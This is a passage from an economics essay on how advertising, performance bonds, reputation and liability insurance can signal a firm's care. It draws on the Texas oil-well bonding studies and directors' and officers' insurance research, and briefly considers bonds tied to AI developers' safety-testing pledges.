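The prospect of repeat purchases doesn't deter a careless seller if customers learn too late, because that seller also collects the $300,000. With partial learning, the careful seller can distinguish itself from the careless one, but it has to spend at least $300,000 to do so, and buyers get nothing from that money except proof that the seller is careful.

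A firm might also close before its customers return. If the careful seller has only a 50% chance of surviving that long, its repeat business is worth $150,000 on average, and the seller will spend no more than $250,000. Lai and Ng (2023), in *Does Competition Increase Advertising?*, add this risk to Milgrom and Roberts's model and find that it can raise or lower firms' advertising spending. This may explain why studies have found different effects of competition on advertising.

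Buyers also need a rough idea of the total spent. Hertzendorf points out that viewers see only a few of the commercials a firm pays for, so a careless seller can buy fewer and hope nobody notices. He argues that celebrity endorsements help careful sellers solve this problem. Someone who sees a single commercial with Elton John can conclude that the firm is spending millions, because hiring him costs that much. Super Bowl commercials have a similar advantage. In 1995 they cost an average of $1 million for 30 seconds, and about half of all Americans were watching.

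### When bad products are cheaper to make

The example assumes that a first sale is worth the same to both sellers, but a careless seller often has lower costs. If both pump makers from the earlier example sell at $900, the careless one earns $450 on each pump and the careful one $150. Bagwell describes a 1978 model by the economist Richard Schmalensee in which this difference leads the sellers of worse products to advertise more. Schmalensee acknowledged that the model has a weakness, because its buyers keep responding to advertising even though it has become a sign of poor quality.

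Kihlstrom and Riordan (1984), in *Advertising as a Signal*, assumed instead that buyers draw the right conclusions. Firms in their model cannot set prices, and they sell at a higher price if buyers believe their products are high-quality than if buyers don't. Bagwell compares advertising in this model to a fee for entering the high-quality market. Whether low-quality firms will pay the fee depends partly on what happens to high-quality firms that don't pay it.

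In one version, buyers eventually recognize every good firm, whether or not it advertises. The careful seller in the example would earn its $300,000 of repeat business anyway, so advertising would gain it only the first $100,000, the same amount the careless seller would gain. Kihlstrom and Riordan show that advertising can signal quality in this version only if good products require specialized assets that add to a firm's fixed costs but not to the cost of each unit. A higher unit cost would make each early sale less profitable for a good firm than for an imitator, while a fixed cost does not change the profit on an extra sale.

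In the other version, a firm that doesn't advertise never gets a good reputation. A firm's repeat business therefore depends on advertising, so advertising can signal quality even if bad products are somewhat cheaper to make. Repeat business counts in favor of advertising only if good sellers have loyal customers they could not have won without it.

### Why price and advertising go together

Milgrom and Roberts's *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1986) considers a single seller that chooses an introductory price and how much to spend on advertising that contains no information about the product. Each buyer who tries the product finds it either satisfactory or worthless, and a better product satisfies more of them. Only satisfied customers buy again. They already know the product suits them, so the seller has no reason to advertise to them and advertises only at the start,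 if at all.

A careful seller wants to make imitation unprofitable at the lowest cost to itself. A dollar of advertising costs the careful seller and an imitator the same, but raising the price can cost the imitator more. At $900, each lost sale costs the careful pump maker $150 in immediate profit and the imitator $450, while both earn the same extra amount from customers who stay. If nobody bought twice, the careful seller would do better to raise its price than to advertise. *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) uses this reasoning to explain why the price of a good new product might start high and then fall as more buyers learn about its quality.

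Repeat business has the opposite effect, because the careful seller's lost customers would have come back. If each would have brought in another $300 later, while an imitator's customers would never have returned, losing a sale costs either seller $450. Raising the price is then no cheaper than advertising as a way to deter imitation. The careful seller should keep raising its price as long as this costs an imitator more than it costs the careful seller. If imitation is still profitable at that point, the careful seller should also advertise.

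This explains why Milgrom and Roberts expect sellers to use the two signals together, but it applies only when higher quality costs more to produce. If the careful seller's unit costs are no higher than its rival's, losing customers always hurts it more than it hurts the rival, and its best signal is a low introductory price with no advertising. A buyer therefore can't conclude from little advertising that a product is bad without knowing something about how much it costs to make.

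### Evidence from products already on sale

Bagwell concludes that we should not expect a consistent correlation between advertising and quality, because so much depends on costs and timing. The studies he surveys generally find a weak correlation, which is stronger for established products. This is consistent with the theory, but the theory is hard to refute because it predicts no particular correlation.

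Researchers have had trouble measuring the kind of quality that advertising is supposed to signal. Caves and Greene (1996), in *Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays*, compared advertising spending with *Consumer Reports* ratings for nearly 200 products. Sahni and Nair (2020), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, consider tests based on public ratings weak, because the theory is about quality that sellers know and buyers don't.

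The theory can also be tested by following products over time. If sellers advertise to prove that a new product is good, they should spend heavily at first and cut back as buyers learn for themselves. Horstmann and MacDonald (2003), in *Is advertising a signal of product quality?*, tested this on the market for compact disc players from 1983 to 1992, and their results did not support the standard account. However, advertising also changes over a product's life for other reasons, such as growing awareness or new competitors.

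Their result may also be better evidence about new products than about advertising in general. An earlier paper, *When Is Advertising a Signal of Product Quality?* (Horstmann and MacDonald, 1994), models buyers who learn a product's quality only partly by using it, as when a disc player works well for a year and then breaks. In this model, neither price nor advertising signals the quality of a new product. Advertising can signal the quality of an established one, because by then the seller of a good product has a larger number of satisfied customers to win back than the seller of a bad one, but buyers are still left with some doubt.

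Data on cars fit Milgrom and Roberts's theory better. Bagwell describes a study by Thomas, Shane and Weigelt, who estimated what each car model should cost given its visible features. Manufacturers tended to advertise a model more if its price was above this estimate, and the relationship was weaker for older models. Models advertised more at launch also sold better five years later. This may be because manufacturers foresaw which cars would satisfy their owners and advertised those more, but the advertising could also have increased later sales directly.

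### Experiments with restaurants

Sahni and Nair avoided many of these problems by changing only whether people knew they were looking at an advertisement. They worked with Zomato, a restaurant-search company, on an experiment in its Android app in August and September 2014. It covered 265,975 users in 13 cities in India, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia, and 622 restaurants that were already paying to advertise on Zomato's website. The app randomly assigned each user to one of three groups. The first saw ordinary search results. The second also saw the advertisers' listings, without a label. The third saw the same listings in the same positions, labelled as advertisements.

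Users called an advertised restaurant in 0.055% of cases when they saw the label and 0.031% when they didn't, an increase of 77%. The call rate with no advertisement was 0.030%, almost the same as for the unlabeled listings. The label hardly changed how many people opened a restaurant's page, so it probably did more than attract attention. It also had a larger effect on people with less information. Among users searching outside their usual city, it raised page visits from 0.71% to 1.73%, compared with a change from 1.11% to 1.17% among other users. Restaurants with fewer ratings also benefited more.

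These users apparently took advertising as a sign that a restaurant was good. To see whether they were right, Sahni and Nair looked up a random sample of restaurants two years later and found 137 that had advertised during the experiment and 146 that hadn't. The advertisers' average rating was 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. Among restaurants with the same rating in 2014, the advertisers' later rating was still 0.18 points higher, which suggests that advertising carried information about quality that wasn't in the earlier ratings. *Advertising as Information for Ranking E-Commerce Search Listings* (Yang, Sahni and colleagues, 2024) studies a shopping platform that takes account of advertising when it ranks products too new to have a sales record.

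Calls were rare, so the experiment's percentages are based on only about 23 calls in the unlabeled group and 161 in the much larger labeled group. Sahni and Nair also couldn't observe sales, although in an older sample of recorded calls to Zomato advertisers, 81% of callers intended to buy something. The comparison of later ratings was not randomized, so a well-run restaurant might advertise more and improve faster without intending to signal anything.

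*Frontiers: Which Firms Gain from Digital Advertising?* (Dai, Kim and Luca) reports an experiment on the review site Yelp that gave three months of free advertising to 7,209 restaurants chosen at random from 18,294. Measures of customers' intention to buy rose by 7% to 19%, and restaurants with higher ratings gained more. Because the advertising was free and randomly assigned, it could not be evidence of a restaurant's quality. But the theory that advertising signals quality requires good sellers to gain more than bad ones from the same campaign, and the higher-rated restaurants did, at least when customers could already see their quality in the ratings.

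I think the Zomato experiment is the stronger evidence that buyers can treat advertising as a signal, because it isolates their reaction to the spending itself. The compact disc study gives reason to doubt that this happens in every market. Restaurants suit Nelson's argument unusually well, since a customer can judge a meal the same evening and might come back the next week.

### Failures that customers rarely see

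Advertising can separate good sellers from bad ones only through what customers experience after they buy, so it is a poor signal of how often a product causes a rare accident.

Suppose that repeat business is worth $300,000 if every customer returns, and that customers leave only if the product fails. With the pump makers' failure rates of 2% and 10%, the careful seller can expect $294,000 of repeat business and the careless seller $270,000. First sales bring in another $100,000, so the careless seller would gain $370,000 by imitating the careful one. The careful seller must spend at least that much to deter imitation, which leaves it at most $24,000 of its own $394,000 gain. If the failure rates were instead one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, the careful seller would have to spend at least $399,700 and would keep at most $270. The careless seller's product would still be ten times as likely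 to fail, but failures would be so rare that both sellers would keep almost all their customers.

A warranty does not have this problem if the seller can afford to honor it. At those lower failure rates, a promise that cost the careless seller $400,000 on average would cost the careful seller $40,000. The payment for each failure would have to be very large, but buyers could use the promise to tell the two sellers apart without having seen an accident.

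## Performance bonds and posted collateral

Buyers may doubt that a seller who promises a very large payment will still have the money when an accident happens. A performance bond answers this doubt by putting the money at risk before work starts. Landfill owners, for example, post bonds against the cost of pollution. (Catastrophe bonds are a different thing despite the name, since they are a form of insurance that protects the firm issuing them.)

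### How a bond works

Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, describes the bonds that Texas requires for oil and gas wells. Producers post a bond with the Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil industry, when they renew their annual operating licenses. The bond mainly requires the producer to prevent pollution of ground and surface water. This includes plugging each well with cement once it stops producing, because an open well can leak into groundwater. If the producer goes out of business and leaves wells unplugged, the state can claim on the bond to pay for plugging them. A producer that deposited cash gets it back after finishing the job safely.

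How much a bond reveals about a firm depends on its terms. Anyone can check whether a well has a cement plug in it. If a producer instead forfeited its bond for "inadequate care", the two sides could argue for years about whether its care was inadequate, and a careless firm might post the bond expecting to win the argument. It also matters who holds the money, because if the holder never makes a claim, the bond is effectively a refundable deposit, which a careless firm can afford as easily as a careful one.

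### What a cash bond costs

A firm that posts cash gives up whatever extra return the money could have earned elsewhere, and it may lose the money itself. If tying up the money costs a share *k* of the bond *w*, and *p* and *q* are now the careful and the careless firm's chances of forfeiting it, the expected costs are

careful firm: *kw* + *pw*

careless firm: *kw* + *qw*

Only the second part differs between the firms. The carrying cost, *kw*, is the same for both, like money spent on advertising.

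The cost of tying up cash can stop a bond from working. A promise to pay a third party $4,000 separated the two pump makers and left the careful one with a profit of $70 a pump. Suppose they must instead post the money in cash for a year at a carrying cost of 5%. The careless maker now loses 15% of the bond on average, so a bond of $2,667 is enough to cancel its $400 gain from imitation. But the careful maker loses 7% of the bond, or $187, which is more than the $150 it earns on each pump before paying for the bond. A larger bond would cost it even more. In this example, no bond can separate the two makers profitably once the carrying cost exceeds 2.8%.

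The problem is worse for rare accidents. If the careful firm has a one in 10,000 chance of forfeiting its bond and the careless firm has a one in 1,000 chance, the expected cost is 5.01% of the bond's value for the careful firm and 5.1% for the careless one. The careless firm is ten times as likely to lose the money, but its expected cost is only about 2% higher. The bond would still ensure that victims received compensation, but it would be a weak signal of care because both firms could post it at nearly the same cost.

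### What a surety adds

Most firms avoid tying up cash by paying a surety, usually an insurance company, to guarantee the bond. The surety examines the firm's finances and safety record, sets a yearly premium, and sometimes asks for collateral. If the firm fails to perform, the surety pays the claim up to the bond's face value and then seeks repayment from the firm. The surety therefore loses money mainly when the firm cannot repay it, whereas an ordinary liability insurer would bear the loss itself.

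In Texas, 97% of bonded producers used a surety or a bank's letter of credit, which works in much the same way. Boomhower reports that the annual premium was typically 1% to 2.5% of the bond's face value but could exceed 10% to 15% for firms with weak finances or poor safety records. At those rates, a $25,000 bond might cost one producer $500 a year and another $3,750. The gap is far wider than with cash, because the surety bases each premium on its own assessment of the producer, while the carrying cost of cash is the same for everyone.

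However, a surety considers both how likely a firm is to cause a claim and whether the firm could repay it. A careful firm with little money may therefore face a high premium, while a rich but careless firm may get a low one. A low premium on a surety bond is good evidence that a firm is either careful or solvent, but an outsider who sees only the premium can't tell which.

A surety may also find it hard to observe how carefully a firm works once the firm has the bond. Boomhower points out that if the surety can't observe this at all, the premium acts like a tax. Some dangerous firms leave the industry because they can't afford the premium, but the ones that stay have no more reason to be careful than before.

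### Reputation as an implicit bond

A firm can also have money at risk without handing it to anyone. If it profits from each sale and customers will leave once they discover it has cheated them, its future profits serve as a bond. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this would be enough to keep a seller honest in a market with no courts. They assumed that when a seller cheats, buyers instantly tell one another, and the seller loses all future sales of anything buyers can't inspect. Even so, a seller whose price only covers its costs will cheat, because it has no future profit to lose. To keep the seller honest, buyers have to pay more than the product costs to make, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money".

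Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives how much extra they must pay. If *c* is the cost of making a good product, *c*₀ is the cost of making the worst product that the law or buyers will tolerate, and *r* is the interest rate over the time buyers take to find out, the price must be

*c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀)

The careful pump costs $750 to make and the careless one $450. If buyers discover the difference after a year and the interest rate is 5%, the price has to be at least $765 (750 + 0.05 × 300) to keep cheating from being more profitable than honesty. At that price, a seller that substitutes a careless pump makes $315 once. An honest seller makes $15 now and $15 every year afterwards, which is also worth $315 at 5% interest.

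The extra $15 a year does not attract new sellers, because it only repays what they lose on entering the market. In Shapiro's model, a new seller has no reputation, so it must sell its first good pump at $450, the price of a careless one. It loses $300 on that sale, and the $15 a year that follows is worth exactly $300. The initial loss is in effect the seller's bond. In Klein and Leffler's account, sellers post this bond by spending the expected profit on things they could not resell, such as a luxurious carpet cut to fit one store. Franchise chains sometimes create a similar bond deliberately by owning or leasing the land under a franchisee's restaurant, so that a franchisee that loses its contract also loses what it has invested in the building.

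The required premium rises quickly when cheating is hard to detect. If buyers take four years to discover a careless pump, the premium rises from $15 to about $65. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing each year, it rises to $150, which brings the price to $900. An informed buyer would pay at most $900 for a careful pump, so if the chance of detection were any lower, buyers would do better to accept careless pumps at $450.

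Reputation also fails if cheating once is profitable enough. Suppose the careful maker sells 1,000 pumps a year at $900 and makes $150 on each, so its future profits are worth $3 million at 5% interest. Then a customer orders 14,000 pumps at once. By filling the order with careless pumps, the maker would save $300 on each, or $4.2 million, which is more than its future profits are worth. The price would have to be $960 to keep the maker honest, and no informed buyer would pay that. Klein and Leffler give money as an extreme case, because a private issuer could print an almost unlimited amount at almost no cost. They suggest that this is why governments usually supply money.

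A seller about to close has a similar temptation to cheat. If everyone knows when the last sale will be, no premium can keep the seller honest on that sale, so buyers won't pay one. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Klein and Leffler note that reputation can still keep the seller honest if buyers know only that it will close someday.

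Reputation gives a small oil producer little reason to plug its wells. Buyers of crude oil don't care who pumped it, so a careful producer can't charge more. The people who drink the nearby groundwater are often not customers. Plugging comes at the end of a well's life, when a small producer may be about to leave the business. So if a bond changes such a producer's behavior, pressure from customers is unlikely to be the reason.

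### The Texas experiment

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas made bonds compulsory. Most of the state's producers were small, and about 80% of the 5,302 firms had revenues below $1.4 million in 2001. The smallest firms accounted for a fifth of the state's production but almost all of its orphan wells, which are wells that owners abandoned without plugging. In 2001 and 2002, the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed, most often because the company had closed and had no assets. Economists call such firms judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay all the damages they could owe, so the part they can't pay doesn't deter them.

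Texas first required bonds in 1991, but it exempted firms with four years of compliance if they paid a "Good Guy Fee" of $100 a year. Firms chose this option in 76% of license renewals over the next decade. During that period, a bond was if anything a bad sign, since a firm with a clean record could avoid one. A law passed in June 2001 ended the exemption. Each firm had to post a bond at its first license renewal from March 2002 onward. It could post either an individual bond of $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

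The timing of the renewals made this close to an experiment. Renewal dates depended on when a firm had first applied for a license, and firms could not change them, so some had to post a bond in March 2002 while similar firms had until February 2003. Boomhower could therefore separate the effect of the bond from the effects of oil prices and other events that affected every firm.

Many small firms left when their renewal came up. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the following estimates for firms that were producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to February.

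| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The low figures for 2003 suggest that some of these firms would have closed soon anyway. But the increase in 2002 is too large to be routine, and it lasted only the twelve months when firms were reaching their deadlines. The same thing happened after the 1991 law.

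The firms that left were also worse risks. In the 2015 version of the study, Boomhower estimated that for 22% of them, plugging all their wells would have cost more than twice their annual revenue, compared with 9.5% of the firms that stayed. The firms that left had broken water protection and plugging rules 42% more often per well. Their wells mostly kept producing, because other companies took over about 88% of their leases (the parcels of land where they had the right to drill). Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed in business cut output by about 5%.

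Such small bonds could have this effect because some producers were also small. A fifth of Texas producers had annual revenues below about $27,000, so a $25,000 bond was roughly equal to a year's revenue for them. A 15% premium would have taken about a seventh of that revenue, before they posted any collateral, but a negligible share of a large company's.

### What happened to the damage

Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells, known as orphan wells, a month before the rule fully applied and about three a month afterwards. Violations of the water protection and plugging rules fell by a little under a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, shows that this improvement came from small drillers, while large ones showed no meaningful change. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by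 69% relative to the number of active rigs.

These results are less certain than the ones about which firms left. Accidents are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after, and other things may have changed in that time. He found no other Texas rule from 2001 or 2002 that seemed likely to explain the improvement, and he also used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison. With Louisiana included, the estimated fall in the share of departing firms that left orphan wells was 4.6 percentage points, almost the same as the estimate from Texas alone. The estimated fall in blowouts was smaller than before, at 51%.

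The drop in blowouts is the hardest result to credit to the bonds. A single blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a $25,000 bond adds very little to what a driller already stands to lose. The drop also began when the law passed in 2001, before anyone had to post a bond under it. Firms may have become more careful early to get better terms from sureties, but the premiums were modest, so this incentive was probably weak. It is easier to believe that the bonds reduced orphan wells, because they chiefly pay for plugging, and small firms used to leave abandoned wells behind.

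Violations per well also fell among firms that stayed in business, by 16% in the 2015 version, compared with 19% when the departing firms are included. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from firms behaving differently rather than from the worst firms leaving. This suggests that sureties either monitored their clients or gave them a reason to keep a clean record.

Under the Texas rule, every producer had a bond after 2002, so a landowner could not distinguish producers by whether they had one. The surety had the useful information, which was reflected in the premiums it charged and in the departure of firms that found the terms too expensive. A voluntary bond might have revealed more about each firm that posted it, but the firms responsible for most of the orphan wells would presumably not have posted one.

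### Bonds that are too small or change hands

The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* (2026) section still sets the same three amounts, which the legislature last revised in 1991 according to the Texas law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody. A producer with 99 wells needs a $50,000 bond, or about $505 a well, while plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. Minimum bonds for wells on federal land are higher, at $150,000 for a single lease or $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* cites state data that put the cost to governments of cleaning up aging oil fields at $151.3 billion, well beyond what the bonds would cover.

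When the bond is much smaller than the cleanup cost, a firm that can afford the cleanup has a reason to sell its old wells to one that can't. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found signs of this in records of hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, and the least valuable wells changed hands most often. According to NBER's 2026 summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a transfer than wells that had stayed with the same operator. The difference was larger for wells that went to small firms.

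Some of these sales make economic sense, since a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer. But we might then expect transferred wells to produce more than others, and overall they produced about the same amount. In the earlier Texas result, compulsory bonds moved wells from weak firms to stronger ones, but the bonds were too small to stop the stronger firms from later selling wells to weaker ones.

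### Capital, disputes and unfair seizure

A larger bond would solve one problem but worsen others. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) observed that economists had made the case for environmental bonds but had done little systematic work on their limitations. They looked to labor economics for lessons, since it has long considered whether workers should post bonds they would lose for poor work.

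Workers seldom post bonds, partly because they don't have the money, and many firms don't either. A large cash requirement can exclude a careful newcomer while admitting a careless but wealthy incumbent. A surety reduces this problem, but it may also demand collateral from a firm with few assets. Boomhower acknowledges that these costs could drive out some firms whose operations were worth more than the damage they caused.

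Another reason is that an employer who keeps forfeited bonds can profit by accusing honest workers. A bond holder could likewise profit by falsely accusing a careful firm. Since wrongful seizures would hit careful and careless firms alike, they would have the same effect as a carrying cost. In the pump example, if tying up the money cost nothing, wrongful seizure of more than 2.8% of bonds would make it unprofitable for the careful maker to distinguish itself. Giving forfeited money to a cleanup fund or to victims would weaken the holder's motive to make false accusations, and an independent arbiter could hear disputes. But disputes are slow and expensive, especially over pollution that might have come from any of several wells.

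The size of a bond is also hard to set when the harm has no precedent. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, argues that firms engaged in unprecedented activities have only a weak incentive to find out whether those activities might have disastrous side effects. He compares such effects to those of thalidomide, a sedative that was found to cause severe birth defects. A bond could strengthen the incentive if the holder returned part of the money as research showed the activity to be safer than feared. The holder would need enough expertise to judge that research, much of which would come from the firm seeking the refund.

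An AI developer's bond would run into most of these difficulties. Suppose a developer had to post $1 billion in cash against a catastrophic accident, at a carrying cost of 5% a year. If the yearly chance of such an accident were 0.1% for a careful developer and 1% for a careless one, the bond would cost the careful developer $51 million a year and the careless one $60 million. Victims would have $1 billion to claim from, but the public would learn mainly that the developer could raise the money. Using a surety might not reveal more, because the premium for a wealthy developer would depend heavily on its ability to repay.

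A bond on a more common and more easily checked failure would separate developers better. A developer could, for example, forfeit the money if it released a model before completing a set of tests it had promised to run. If a careful developer had a 5% chance of breaking that promise in a given year and a careless one had a 50% chance, the same $1 billion bond would cost the careful developer $100 million and the careless one $550 million. The bond could back a safety pledge that the developer had already published, adding the penalty that the pledge lacks. Someone outside the company would still have to verify that the tests had taken place, and the bond would show only that the developer expected to run them, not that they were good at finding dangerous behavior.

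## What it reveals when a firm buys insurance

Unlike a firm that uses a surety, a firm that buys liability insurance passes to its insurer some of the cost that was supposed to deter careless sellers. Buying insurance could even be a bad sign, because firms that expect trouble gain the most from it. But the firm has to find an insurer willing to take the risk, and that insurer may have examined the firm more closely than any customer could.

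### Why riskier firms want more cover

Adverse selection is the tendency of customers with the highest hidden risk to want the most cover. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), Rothschild and Stiglitz worked out how it affects a market in which customers know their own chance of an accident and insurers don't.

Customers in their model dislike risk and differ only in how likely they are to have an accident. If insurers could see the difference, competition would give everyone full cover at a premium equal to their expected claims. If insurers couldn't see it, they couldn't keep selling everyone the same policy. The price would have to reflect the average risk, so a rival could offer a little less cover at a lower price per dollar of cover. Low-risk customers would switch, because they are less likely to need the missing cover, and the first insurer would lose money on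 the high-risk customers who stayed. The only outcome that can last has two policies. High-risk customers buy full cover at a price that reflects their risk. Low-risk customers pay less per dollar of cover but can buy only partial cover, too little to attract high-risk customers.

Suppose a careful and a careless firm are each worth $100 million. Each year the careful firm has a 1% chance of facing a $50 million claim and the careless firm has a 5% chance, so full cover at a fair price costs the careless firm $2.5 million. Suppose also that the owners' satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their firm's worth, a standard way to represent dislike of risk. Insurers can then offer only about $11.7 million of cover at the careful firm's fair price, because the careless firm would want any larger policy at that price too. The careful firm pays about $117,000 for this cover and would bear the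 other $38.3 million of a claim itself. Anyone who knows how much cover each firm bought can therefore tell that the fully insured firm is the careless one.

Going without full cover costs the careful firm the equivalent of almost $100,000 a year, and the careless firm gains nothing from this. The arrangement also requires insurers to know each customer's total cover. Otherwise the careless firm could buy four of the small policies and get $47 million of cover for less than $500,000. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that many insurers prevent this by paying only for losses that no other policy covers.

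The two policies may not last if there are few high-risk customers. In the example, if fewer than about 6% of firms were careless, a rival could attract both types with a single policy priced for the average risk. That policy would not last either, so Rothschild and Stiglitz conclude that such a market may have no stable outcome.

Heavy cover is a bad sign in this model because firms differ only in how risky they are. Real firms also differ in how much they dislike risk. If unusually cautious managers both prevent accidents and buy a lot of insurance, heavy cover could be a good sign.

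### Risk that the owner keeps

*Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (Leland and Pyle, 1977) analyzes an entrepreneur who knows that a project is good but can't prove it to investors. Investors can see what share of the project the entrepreneur keeps. Keeping a large share means not spreading that money over many investments, which is worthwhile only if the project is good. Investors therefore pay more for a project when the entrepreneur keeps a larger share.

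In their worked example, if we ignore interest, a project that costs *K* and whose owner keeps a share *a* has a market value of

*K* + *bZ*[−ln(1 − *a*) − *a*]

Here *b* measures the owner's dislike of risk and *Z* is the part of the project's risk unrelated to the wider market. The expression in brackets is 0.19 if the owner keeps half and 0.81 if the owner keeps 80%. Keeping 80% therefore signals about four times as much value above cost as keeping half.

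This signal works only if the owner bears the risk. Leland and Pyle point out that the amount a firm borrows is not a reliable signal if its owner can cheaply offset the borrowing in private. The same objection applies to insurance. An owner who kept 80% of a project and secretly insured against its failure would look as confident as an uninsured owner but have much less to lose.

A seller can weaken its signal in the same way by insuring the liability it accepts. In the pump example, promising a third party $4,000 for each failure cost the careless maker an average of $400 a pump, which canceled its gain from passing for careful. Suppose an insurer covers the promised payments for both makers at the same premium. If each makes half the pumps, the average failure rate is 6% and the premium is $240 a pump. The careless maker now gains $160 on each pump by making the promise. The careful maker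 earns $150 on each pump before paying the premium, so it loses $90.

But if the insurer charged each maker its own expected payout, $80 for the careful one and $400 for the careless one, they would face the same average costs as before, and the promise would still distinguish them. Insurance weakens the signal to the extent that the premium doesn't reflect the seller's own risk.

### An inspector with its own money at stake

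Leland and Pyle also explain why an insurer's judgment might be worth more than a paid inspector's. A firm that sells information about quality has trouble making money from it, because buyers can pass the information on. Buyers also can't easily tell good research from bad, so thorough research may earn no more than sloppy research. These problems are smaller if the firm uses its information to decide where to put its own money. An insurer does this whenever it sells a policy, and it loses money if it misjudges the risk.

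Good firms have a reason to seek out such an insurer. Leland and Pyle describe how the best risks would go to whoever could recognize them, rather than accept a price based on the average. The average quality of those left would then fall, so the next best would leave too, until only the worst remained. Grossman's apple sellers revealed what was in their boxes for much the same reason.

Suppose both firms in the insurance example buy $50 million of cover and any claim uses all of it. If we ignore the insurer's expenses and profit, an insurer that can tell the firms apart charges the careful firm $0.5 million a year and the careless firm $2.5 million. Anyone who sees these premiums can tell which firm is careful.

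If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones and has equal numbers of each, it has to charge both $1.5 million. The premium then doesn't show which kind a firm is, and the careful firm pays $1 million more than its expected claims while the careless firm pays $1 million less. If the careful firm's owners dislike risk as much as before, they would pay at most about $0.7 million for the cover, so they would go without. The insurer would then have only careless customers and would have to charge them $2.5 million, and having insurance would mark a firm as careless.

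Even an accurate premium can mislead people who don't know what cover it buys. A firm can lower its premium by buying less cover or by accepting a retention, which is the part of an insured loss that the firm pays itself.

| Firm and policy | Fair premium | Premium per $100 of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, $50 million of cover | $0.5 million | $1 |
| Careful, $40 million of cover above a $10 million retention | $0.4 million | $1 |
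| Careless, $50 million of cover | $2.5 million | $5 |
| Careless, first $10 million of a loss only | $0.5 million | $5 |

A careless firm with $10 million of cover can pay the same premium as a careful firm with $50 million. So insurance reveals quality only if insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones and charge them different prices, and outsiders can see both the price and the terms. An insurer's refusal to offer any cover could be even more informative than a high price, but a firm that was refused can say it chose not to buy.

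### Insurance for company directors

The best evidence on these conditions comes from directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company or its managers, typically over misleading statements that raised the share price. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) cites a 2005 survey in which every public company that responded had this insurance. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing about a company from the fact that it has a policy. But they might be able to infer what managers know from how much cover the company buys, and what the insurer knows from the premium it charges.

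Chalmers, Dann and Harford (2002), in *Managerial Opportunism?*, used confidential insurance records for 72 companies that first sold shares to the public between 1992 and 1996. Companies that bought more cover at the time of the offering had worse share returns over the next three years. One explanation is that managers knew the shares were overpriced and bought more cover because they expected lawsuits, much as high-risk customers do in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model. Chalmers and colleagues compare this to insiders trading their own company's shares. However, the sample was small, and the result doesn't show that managers were working against the existing owners, who also gain if new investors pay too much.

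Moral hazard might also have contributed to the poor returns, if managers with more protection from lawsuits took less care. In a study of Canadian companies, Zhihong Chen, Oliver Zhen Li and Hong Zou link D&O insurance to lower-quality financial reporting and a higher cost of raising money from shareholders (described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology [HKUST], 2018).

A change in German law provides some evidence that retentions help. In 2009, Germany began requiring managers to pay part of any insured loss themselves. Lin, Officer and colleagues, in *Is Skin in the Game a Game Changer?*, found that the share prices of affected companies rose around when the rule was first announced, which suggests that investors expected managers to behave better. American managers usually kept none of this risk. In the survey that Baker and Griffith cite, 98% of US companies with D&O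 insurance had no deductible on the part that protects individual managers.

Other evidence suggests the amount of cover often reveals very little. *Is the Demand for Corporate Insurance a Habit?* finds that Canadian companies mostly based their cover on what they had bought the year before. Their finances and governance had no apparent effect, and there was no sign that managers used inside knowledge. This conflicts with Chalmers and colleagues' interpretation, but both findings could be right, because a company selling shares for the first time has to decide how much cover it needs as a public company, while an established one can renew its old policy. The amount may therefore reveal most when a company first buys insurance or suddenly changes its cover.

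### What goes into the premium

To find out how insurers set prices, Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people in the directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance business between late 2004 and early 2006, including 21 underwriters, the employees who decide which risks to accept. Every underwriter tried to pick better companies than their competitors did. Baker and Griffith had expected some insurers to spread their risk by insuring a small slice of every company, as an index fund buys a small share of every stock, but none did.

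Underwriters had access to information that investors lacked. They met senior managers, usually after signing nondisclosure agreements, and asked about strategy, accounting and plans. One insurer had kept a database since 1996 of directors and officers whom shareholders had sued, to check each person's history. Underwriters also gave a lot of weight to a company's culture and its managers' character, which investors can't easily judge from published accounts.

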